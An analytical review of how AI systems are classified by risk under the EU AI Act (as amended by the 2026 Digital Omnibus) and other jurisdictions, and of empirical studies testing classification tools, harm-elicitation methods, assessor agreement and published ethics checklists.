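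Article 27 of the EU AI Act separately requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what specific harms those groups could suffer, who will oversee it, and what they will do if a harm occurs. A town council that buys a CV-screening tool must do this assessment, but a supermarket chain with the same tool generally doesn't have to, even if it rejects many more applicants.

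The Digital Omnibus lets these deployers reuse or refer to relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. It also requires the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, to write a questionnaire for the formal assessment and offer an automated version. Many deployers will therefore do their formal assessment by filling in a form, and it will have the same weaknesses as other forms.

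### No official way to calculate

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Gasiola and colleagues found that the Commission had published no specific method for calculating it. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a method that gets their systems into a lower risk class.

The probability of harm depends heavily on which event is assessed. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects one application in a thousand, and an employer receives 5,000 a year. The probability that a given applicant is wrongly rejected is 0.1%, but the probability that at least one is wrongly rejected during the year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Both figures are correct, so a vendor that wants an exemption has an incentive to report the first. Gasiola and colleagues suggest a severity-first approach, which would make this choice matter less because a low probability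 could not so easily offset a grave harm.

Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems also don't address risk directly. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters classified each one as addressing an AI-specific source of risk, prescribing a process, or requiring a document, and only a minority directly addressed a source of risk. This count may understate how much the Act does about risk, because the duty to run a risk management system is classified as a process, and a provider that takes this duty seriously may find more risks than any list would include. However, a provider that doesn't take it seriously can still produce many of the required documents.

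### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
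| High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

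The delay has a larger effect than the table suggests, because high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. A vendor that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could still be selling it to private employers in 2030 without an Article 9 assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design changes. How much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change, since few vendors go three years without changing their software.

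The Omnibus moves machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) notes that toys, lifts and medical devices stay in the high-risk regime. Legislators also narrowed the term "safety component" for all products, so AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

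The ban on "nudification" apps and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material took effect this week. The Commission counts it as a ninth prohibited practice, though the legal text adds two points. The ban covers systems made to produce such material and systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce it because their providers lack reasonable safeguards. An image generator can therefore move in or out of the prohibited class depending on how good its filters are. This is unusual in the Act, which normally classifies a system first and then requires its provider to mitigate the risks.

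The Commission originally proposed ending registration for providers that exempt themselves under Article 6(3), according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final law keeps registration but removes from the form both the list of countries where the system is on sale and the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not to be high-risk. The public will be able to see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not its reasons, so a journalist or rival who suspects a bad exemption will have much less information for checking it.

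The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain the high-risk classification with practical examples. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the consultation ends on 23 July and the target for a final version is the end of 2026. The draft is not binding, but it addresses a common way of trying to avoid the high-risk classification. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that putting a human in the process does not affect the classification, because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

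### Too little relief, or too little protection

Some critics think the Omnibus did little besides give companies more time. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's problems lie in its design. Providers can show compliance by following harmonised technical standards, but most of these do not exist yet, and a standard broad enough for both hospitals and police forces may be of little use to either. There are also too few qualified bodies to carry out assessments across several product laws. She praises the new prohibition as the one case where legislators identified a specific problem and fixed it.

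The record on standards supports her. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. But Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and the Act can apply without them. It legally needs national enforcement authorities, which member states have been slow to set up. If Caroli is right, finishing the standards by December 2027 would solve only part of the problem, probably the smaller part.

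Trade unions make the opposite complaint. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. They object that machinery makers now have no directly applicable AI rules until the Commission writes new ones, which could take until August 2028, and that nobody knows how fully the new rules will match the old ones.

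Part of that gap would exist anyway, because high-risk duties for the other regulated products don't start until August 2028 either. Forklifts therefore lose no time compared with lifts, but the unions have lost certainty about what the rules for machinery will contain. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but if the Commission is late, machinery will have no AI-specific rules when those for the other products take effect.

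Both complaints stem from a disagreement about fixed risk classes. The main advantage of these classes is that a vendor can usually find its system's class by reading a list, and cannot lower it with a flattering risk estimate. Regulators also need very few resources to apply them. But a list works only as well as the type of use predicts actual harm. Where it predicts harm poorly, careful vendors must meet requirements meant for careless ones, and harmful systems in unlisted uses go unexamined.

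The Article 6(3) exemption is meant to loosen the classes for harmless systems, but it brings back the self-assessment that fixed classes were supposed to avoid. No comparable rule moves a system into the high-risk class when it proves harmful. A refund agent that treats customers badly does not become high-risk, even if somebody has measured the damage. The Omnibus added no uses to Annex III. The Commission can add them, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed.

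The fixed list seems worth keeping as a first stage, because without it every provider would assess its own systems' risk with no official method. The case for publishing the reasons behind each exemption is also strong, but legislators have just decided against it.

### Classifying by capability and size

Lists of uses work badly for models with many possible uses. The EU instead classifies general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, by capability. A model with sufficiently advanced capabilities is classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025.

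Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The number of operations is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in the training text. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and exceed it.

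This is in effect a one-question screening tool, quick to apply and fairly hard to manipulate. Raposo objects that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold, but those are mostly the developers it is meant for. A more serious weakness is that training methods improve, so a new model may match an older one's capabilities with a tenth of the computation and fall below the threshold. The Act allows for some errors of this kind, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not.

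The duties that follow concern the developer's organisation as much as the model. Those developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A developer can fill these roles without knowing what a particular customer does with the model.

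California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

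Revenue is easy to check and spares small firms, but it measures a firm's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its system. Neither state law would cover a ten-person company whose CV tool discriminates against mothers. SB 53 covers a dangerous model that its developer uses only in its own laboratory, while the EU list does little about such a model. The two kinds of classification address different harms, and a CV tool built on a large general-purpose model can fall under both, with the duties split between the model's developer and the tool's vendor.

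### "High-impact" and "high-risk" outside Europe

Other governments have also classified AI by use, as Canada does with its impact levels. The table compares three sets of rules, using the CV tool as a test case.

| Rules | What puts a system in the class | A private employer's CV tool | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies: "high-impact" | Output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Not covered; the rules bind agencies only | Memorandum of April 2025 |
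| South Korea: "high-impact" | Use in a listed area, with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights | Covered, if the effect is significant | In force since January 2026; fines suspended for at least a year |
| Colorado's 2024 act: "high-risk" | System makes, or is a substantial factor in, a consequential decision | Covered | Postponed to June 2026, with a narrower replacement before lawmakers that spring |

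In the US, memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and give people a way to appeal. Because of the words "principal basis", an agency could argue that a system is not high-impact if staff make the decision and the AI only informs them. The European Commission rejects this argument for the EU in its draft guidelines. If those staff follow the system's advice 99 times out of 100, the two approaches would put nearly identical systems in different classes.

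South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to check in advance whether their system is high-impact, and lets them ask the science ministry for a ruling. An EU provider that exempts itself has no such procedure and may learn that it was wrong only when an authority investigates. The Korean act also sets separate safety duties for models above a computing threshold, so it classifies systems by both impact and computing power. Its assessment requirement is weaker, because companies must only make an effort to assess how a high-impact system affects basic rights.

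Colorado's 2024 act was the closest U.S. law to the European model. It would have required deployers to assess the impact of systems used in employment, lending, housing and other consequential decisions. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, then took up a replacement that relied more on notices and explanations to the people affected than on assessing risk beforehand. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to what Colorado now requires of employers.

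## Tests with practitioners and assessors

The quality of a risk classification depends on the answers people give, and researchers have tested those answers less often than the number of published instruments would suggest. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, analysed 37 publications that evaluated checklists, design playbooks, software and other tools for handling ethical problems in AI development. Most of the evaluations were about usability, with far less attention to effectiveness, meaning whether a tool changes how people develop AI systems.

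The difference matters because a team can find a form clear, finish it in an hour, and then release the same refund agent it would have released anyway. Later studies have gone somewhat further by recording how people classify their own systems, counting the harms they think of, and measuring whether assessors agree.

### Classifying systems under the EU AI Act

*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) describes a web tool that leads users through the Act's risk classes one question at a time. Two legal experts checked the questions. Users could open definitions, examples and the text of the law, or look up an expert to contact. All the testers worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees.

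In the first phase, 11 people each classified a system from their own work while at least two researchers watched. One system looked for fights in camera footage from trains, and another was a chatbot about cybersecurity. Participants often found it hard to tell whether their software was an "AI system". They also had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because the EU's Machinery Regulation defined it differently. An engineer who knew that law well could therefore get the answer wrong without noticing. Legislators have since narrowed the AI Act's definition of the term.

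The question on prohibited practices concerned what the system was "intended to" do, but several participants considered how someone might misuse it, and often chose the wrong class as a result. For example, the owner of the train software might reason that a police force could use it to track passengers, and tick a prohibited practice that nobody intends. Schnitzer and colleagues blame the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their outcomes, while Article 6 describes kinds of system. The mistake is understandable because a provider of a high-risk system must consider foreseeable misuse when it later assesses the risks.

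In the second phase, 67 people used the tool alone while it logged their clicks. Afterwards, 21 (31%) said particular questions had been difficult. Nine named the question about whether any of 20 other EU laws, or groups of laws, requires a third-party assessment of the product. Only six of the 67 looked up the expert's contact details, although having an expert available scored highest in the questionnaire. A few people probably need the expert badly, but the company could easily conclude from its click data that nobody does.

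The study recorded behaviour and opinions but does not report how many of the 78 participants chose the right class. Even in the first phase, when researchers were there to help, only half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool on their own. Reported difficulty is a poor substitute for an error rate, because a person who misreads a question may still find it easy. Schnitzer and colleagues write that explanations and examples can significantly improve classification. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group, since every participant had access to them.

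Hanif and colleagues had tested accuracy two years earlier, in *Tough Decisions?* (2023). People without legal training classified cases considerably more accurately, and faster, when they used a decision tree. This is encouraging for simple guided forms. But the tree was based on a draft of the Act, and written cases leave out much of the difficulty that the 11 observed employees had with real systems, some of which were still changing.

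### Letting a language model classify

Classification takes time and legal knowledge, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, then classify each one under the Act. It rated 80 as high-risk. Two technology specialists, a compliance expert and nine people with legal backgrounds reviewed the results, and the paper reports an accuracy of over 85%. If the reviewers saw the model's answers before forming their own, that figure is probably too high, because people may accept a reasonable answer that they would not have reached independently.

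A newer benchmark, *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026), has results for each risk level. One language model wrote 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each for a specified risk level. A second, fairly small model then retrieved relevant articles of the Act and classified the descriptions. In the table, recall is the share of descriptions written for a level that the second model classified correctly, and precision is the share of its labels for that level that were right.

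| Intended level | Descriptions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% |

The model missed about 10 of the 86 high-risk systems, which is the most worrying result for a company that wants to obey the law. Its most common error, which was less serious, was to label too many systems as limited risk. It gave about 145 systems that label, roughly twice the correct number, and most of the extra ones must have been minimal-risk systems. A firm that relied on the model would publish some unnecessary notices telling people they are dealing with an AI.

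These percentages show how often the classifier agreed with the instructions given to the model that wrote the descriptions. No legal expert validated the labels, and some are doubtful. Davvetas and colleagues themselves mention a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which could count as high-risk or prohibited. They also define limited risk partly by Article 10, which sets data rules for high-risk systems, so the labels, not the classifier, may cause some of the confusion at the lower levels. The descriptions are easier to classify than real documents. One says that a prohibited system "subtly nudges shoppers" through hidden audio without their conscious awareness, and few vendors would describe their product that way.

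Other benchmarks have similar problems with their answer keys. *T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (2026) uses 1,035 curated cases and lists the lack of independent legal review among its limitations. The next planned step is to have two lawyers label about 150 of the cases and to calculate kappa. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), published last month, tests whether models can answer questions about the Act. One question concerns an organisation that licenses a system, retrains it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. The benchmark's answer key reflects the law as of 1 May 2026, almost three months before the Digital Omnibus took effect, so a model that correctly gives the current date for the high-risk duties could lose marks.

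Newer and larger models would very likely score better on all these tests. A company would learn more by testing a model on a few dozen of its own systems, with two lawyers classifying each system separately and comparing their answers with the model's. Cases on which the lawyers disagree should stay in the results, because the company will have to decide those too.

### Finding harms nobody has listed

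Many impact assessments include a blank field for potential harms, and some developers don't fill it in. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether stories could help developers fill it in. To recruit developers who were not already committed to responsible AI, they mentioned evaluating machine learning in general in their advertisements and screened out applicants with a strong interest in ethics. They still judged five of the 29 participants to be committed advocates.

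Each participant filled in two parts of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment form for a project of their own, one on unfair allocation of resources and opportunities and the other on stereotyping and demeaning output. Everyone did the first part without help. For the second, a tool generated two short stories about how the project might hurt someone. Each participant was randomly assigned either ordinary stories, written from a simple prompt, or "sticky" ones, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a maintenance system neglects a lift because its only user is a disabled employee.

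| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first part (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second part | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first part | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second part | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The comparison between the two kinds of story is fairly strong evidence, because practice or tiredness should have affected both groups similarly. A developer of code-generation tools spent two minutes on the first part and listed no harms. After reading the sticky stories, the developer accepted that the model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

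The size of the effect is easy to overstate. The paper's introduction mentions ten times more time on finding harms, but the sticky group spent twice as long as the other group on the second part. Some of that time went on reading, and one participant asked for three extra stories and took 31 minutes. The sticky group also happened to be quicker on the first part, which makes its percentage increase look larger. Nahar and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a clear difference.

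They counted harms and categories of harm without judging how likely or serious each one was. Stories chosen for severity and surprise could draw attention to the wrong things. A team working on the retailer's refund agent might spend an hour discussing a customer who loses her home after a refused refund, and never ask for error rates by group. There is slight evidence of this problem in the stories themselves, since a language model rated 89% of the sticky ones relevant to the system, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones.

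Two months later the researchers emailed 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six from the sticky group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. The three from the ordinary group mostly reported things they intended to do. People who had changed something were presumably more willing to reply, and nobody inspected their projects.

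Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, tested a longer form, an impact assessment template. They developed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 people experienced in impact assessment or responsible computing, then gave it to 15 research interns at a large American technology company for a week. Users of the template first consider the people affected, then possible harms from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse, and then mitigation.

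The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on the form, and their answers ranged from 147 to 1,312 words. Twelve of the 15 agreed that it had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the negative effects of their research. One had assumed that assistive technology for blind people could do no harm, but found some unintended consequences while filling in the form and planned to change the design. The interns rated the form lower for helping them plan mitigations, and some wanted more support in judging how likely a harm was and how large it would be.

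All 15 participants would recommend the template to others, but only seven would use it again themselves. The main complaint was its length. One intern would fill it in for discussion at a project meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily. There was no comparison group, so participants might have had many of the same ideas if they had spent the 81 minutes writing without the template. Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the quality of impact statements written with and without it, which would help show how much difference the template makes.

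### Whether assessors agree

Two studies from 2026 show that whether assessors give the same harm the same rating depends heavily on what they have to judge.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets AI shopping agents pay for things. In one, a merchant's misleading catalogue entry and price quote help get an agent permission to spend $80 on a $50 camera. One rater had scored all the threats, and the researchers wanted to know whether other people would put them in the same severity bands.

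Eight people from universities and companies each scored 15 threats, covering 25 different threats in total. For each threat, they answered 21 fairly narrow questions, 11 from a standard scheme for rating software flaws and 10 about AI agents. The researchers calculated a severity band from the answers. This band matched the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

The questionnaire gave the raters the threats and the payment system's setup, so they did not have to work out either themselves. They could also disagree on several of the 21 answers and still reach the same band. The result is good evidence that different people can apply this scoring procedure consistently, but little evidence that two security teams without this information would raise the same concerns.

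Agreement was much lower in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After a 90-minute session practising and discussing the rating scales, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from language models to invented messages about mental health. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Across all ratings, it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters or from measurement error.

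The worst result was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the first psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeking professional help.

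More training would probably not have resolved the disagreement, because both psychiatrists understood the scale but differed on what a good reply is. A narrower question, such as "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?", would have produced almost perfect agreement, but it would also have settled the dispute in the strict psychiatrist's favour without any debate. Averaging their scores to 3 would have represented neither view.

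Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in their table the average deviation was slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points) than for suicidal thoughts (0.598). The broader pattern holds, since the figure for attention deficit disorder was only 0.461. The scores on the two harm scales are harder to interpret. The paper first describes 5 as the best score on every scale, then treats the strict psychiatrist's high scores for harm as a sign that this person saw more danger. If 5 was the best score on those scales too, the high scores mean that this psychiatrist saw less danger. With only three raters, the study also cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

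### When 88% agreement is poor

Agreement coefficients can be low even when raters usually give the same answers. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes having language models score the advice that AI systems give to professionals, so that institutions can look for patterns in the scores much as epidemiologists do with disease. In a small demonstration, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged treatment plans for 19 invented rheumatology cases, each with one plan from GPT-3.5, one from GPT-4 and one from a board of specialists. It scored all 57 plans twice under the same instructions, which tests only its consistency.

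| Score | Same answer both times | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with treatment guidelines | 84% | 0.79 |
| Support from evidence | 81% | 0.74 |
| Risk level | 88% | 0.16 |

Risk level had the highest raw agreement but by far the lowest kappa, because the judge rated 52 of the 57 plans as high-risk. The published figures fit the following breakdown.

| | Second run: high | Second run: lower |
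|---|---|---|
| First run: high | 49 | 3 |
| First run: lower | 4 | 1 |

The two runs agree on 50 of 57 plans, or 87.7%. But if each run had assigned the same number of high ratings at random, they would still have agreed on 85.4% of the plans (52/57 × 53/57 + 5/57 × 4/57). Kappa is therefore (0.877 − 0.854) / (1 − 0.854), or about 0.16. In this breakdown, at least one run gave a lower rating to eight plans, and both runs did so for only one.

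Tempest-Walters attributes the low kappa to this uneven distribution and expects the score to be more useful where severity varies more. That may be right, since a kappa from 57 mostly serious cases doesn't measure how the judge would handle a mix of serious and trivial ones. But for an organisation that wants to sort cases like these, the low kappa is more informative than the percentage agreement, because rating every case "high" would have produced 100% agreement.

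Lopsided ratings can make a good result look better or worse, depending on the statistic. For the payment threats, Aviv and colleagues report agreement of 0.984 on a measure that is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, and 0.802 (95% interval 0.520 to 0.978) on another. Both measures give partial credit for near misses. Readers shown only the first number would have no apparent reason to doubt the result. Publishing the full table of ratings avoids this problem because readers can see which cases the assessors disagreed about.

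### Testing outcomes, as surgeons have

Medical researchers have tried to answer the harder question of whether a checklist prevents harm. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues studied eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's checklist with 3,955 treated afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%.

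A much larger test followed in Ontario. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, a range that includes a modest benefit but excludes a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals.

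Several differences between the studies might explain the conflict. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, and local teams trained the staff. Most of the fall in deaths there came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where surgery was more dangerous to begin with. Ontario's hospitals were under pressure from the provincial government to adopt a checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. Those reports show that somebody completed the form, which could happen even if nobody listened as the surgeon read it aloud. Haynes and colleagues also measured what staff did, and found that the share of patients who received all six of the safety measures they tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

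Both studies compared one period with another, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected the results. Haugen and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2015 trial at two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell too, but by too little to rule out chance. Overall, the evidence suggests that a surgical checklist can prevent harm when staff use it properly, but that requiring hospitals to have one may achieve very little.

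No comparable trial of an AI ethics instrument appears to exist. Such a trial might compare, for example, how many customers or patients AI systems wrongly turned away at organisations with and without a particular checklist. Among the recent studies, the follow-up by Nahar and colleagues comes closest, but it relies on nine emails in which people reported what they had done.

Such a trial would be harder than a surgical one. Hospitals already record deaths, while a company may never learn that its agent wrongly refused a refund. Surgeons repeat similar operations thousands of times, but AI products differ and change every few months. A trial would still be feasible for some harms. A large retail group could introduce a checklist to its product teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did. Auditors who don't know which teams have the checklist could review a sample of each system's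 refusals.

If the checklist cut wrongful refusals from 6% to 3%, a trial would need about 750 audited decisions with the checklist and 750 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would be affordable if these decisions were independent, but one faulty system can make the same mistake hundreds of times, so the number of systems matters more than the number of decisions. A retailer with four AI products could not run the trial alone, but a regulator or trade body able to enrol a few dozen firms probably could.

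## What completed checklists and public registers show

Some people fill in these forms outside research studies, because a conference or a law requires it. Thousands of their completed forms are now public. The forms show who answered, whether the answers are consistent and roughly how much effort went into them. It is much harder to tell from the forms whether filling them in prevented any harm.

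### 3,214 checklists from one conference

EMNLP is a large conference on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Researchers who submit papers to it complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, which has 23 questions about risks, data, experiments, human participants and the use of AI assistants. The organisers published the checklists for papers accepted to the 2025 conference. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed all 73,922 answers from the main track and from Findings, a track for papers with narrower contributions or less exhaustive evaluation.

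The form has five parts. Everyone must answer the first, and each of the other four opens with a question about whether it applies, such as whether the authors used human annotators. Authors who answer yes to a detailed question have to cite a section of their paper, and those who answer no have to explain why.

| | Main track | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,809 | 1,405 |
| Answers of "yes" | 57.8% | 55.5% |
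| Answers of "no" | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Answers of "not applicable" | 30.9% | 32.4% |
| Explanations for "no" judged poor | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| Checklists that contradict themselves | 15.5% | 18.1% |

Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers from PDF files. They checked 2,911 items from 71 papers by hand and found three errors, so the transcription is reliable, though the interpretation is more doubtful.

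The paper classified explanations of more than ten words as adequate, those of one to ten words as brief, and those with no words as empty. Of 2,074 explanations in the main track, 721 were brief and 213 were empty, and together they make up the "poor" 45%. The empty ones are hard to defend, but they are only a tenth of the total. Some of the brief ones may be good. The paper's appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but at eight words it would count as poor. "We did not discuss this because we did not consider it to be relevant" would count as adequate because it has 14 words, although it explains nothing.

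Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a short explanation can be adequate, but still recommend a minimum word count for future forms. Authors would probably write more in response, and the measured quality would rise whether or not the explanations improved.

A checklist contradicts itself if researchers mark a part as not applicable but answer yes to a question inside it. The abstract gives the share of contradictory checklists as 6%, but the detailed results give 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers, or 15.5%. The higher figure is more credible because the paper breaks it down by part of the form. Contradictions appeared in 171 papers for the part on "scientific artifacts", such as code, data sets and models, and in 12 for the part on AI assistants.

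Jinnath and Zhao blame the contradictions on careless authors. The wording may also be at fault, since someone who only used another team's data set could easily answer no to the question about "artifacts" and then correctly report having cited the data set's creators. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the online form should disable the remaining questions in a part after an author answers no to the opening one. This would remove every contradiction, but an author who misunderstood the opening question would skip the questions about privacy without anyone noticing.

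The most quoted result will probably be that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. The question was "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The paper counts 223 explanations for a "no" in the main track, about 12% of papers, so most of the 53% presumably answered "not applicable". That answer may be fair for a paper on medieval Icelandic grammar and poor for one on automated persuasion, but both would count toward the 53%. Jinnath and Zhao also describe authors who answered "no" as claiming that their work has no risks, when those authors said only that they did not discuss any.

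Jinnath and Zhao found that some papers answered "yes" and cited a limitations section as their discussion of risks, although the section covered only technical details. They did not have time to check systematically whether the cited sections answer the questions. Fewer than 47% of papers may therefore usefully discuss risks, even if far fewer than 53% of authors dismissed the subject.

As a rough substitute, they divided the number of section references in each checklist by the number of different sections cited. The median was 2.25, and they labelled 132 checklists with a ratio above 4 as problematic. The worst had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections, which leaves a reviewer with a lot of searching. But in a short paper, a single section on the experiments may answer all four questions about them.

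The paper's "compliance" figures also need care, because they measure the share of authors who answered "yes". Compliance with the questions on human participants was less than a third of the level elsewhere. But many NLP papers have no human participants, and their authors can correctly answer "not applicable", which lowers the figure even though they did nothing wrong. The share of "yes" answers among papers that used human annotators would be more informative.

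The collection contains only accepted papers, so it cannot show whether careful answers help a paper get accepted, or whether a question about risks ever persuaded anyone to abandon a project. An earlier study, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), examined 10,405 anonymous submissions that came with an older reproducibility checklist. Submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Reviewers may have rewarded good reporting, or good researchers may report more, but either way authors had a reason to answer yes. Some gave the same answer to every item, which Jinnath and Zhao interpret as a sign that they did not take the list seriously.

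Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers reported more technical details, such as training settings, after conferences introduced the checklist. This is modest evidence that a checklist can change what people write down. However, the researchers already had these details, while discussing risks requires new thinking. The EMNLP answers are consistent with this difference, since "yes" was more common for technical reporting than for risks.

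### Canada's published assessments

Canadian federal departments must publish the final results of their algorithmic impact assessments, the scored questionnaires that determine a system's risk level, before a system goes into production. The directive that requires this took effect in April 2019. By August 2024 departments had published 22 assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Nearly half were for the immigration department.

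The Open Government Portal also has assessments from Veterans Affairs, for mental health and disability benefits, and from the Public Health Agency, for checking travellers' proof of vaccination. The border agency assessed a smartphone app that uses facial recognition, and the Treasury Board Secretariat published an assessment of its own hiring pilot. GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026), published in March, covers a tool that helps staff with public servants' pay cases. Departments have probably added more since then, because *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for AI compliance in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply with the directive.

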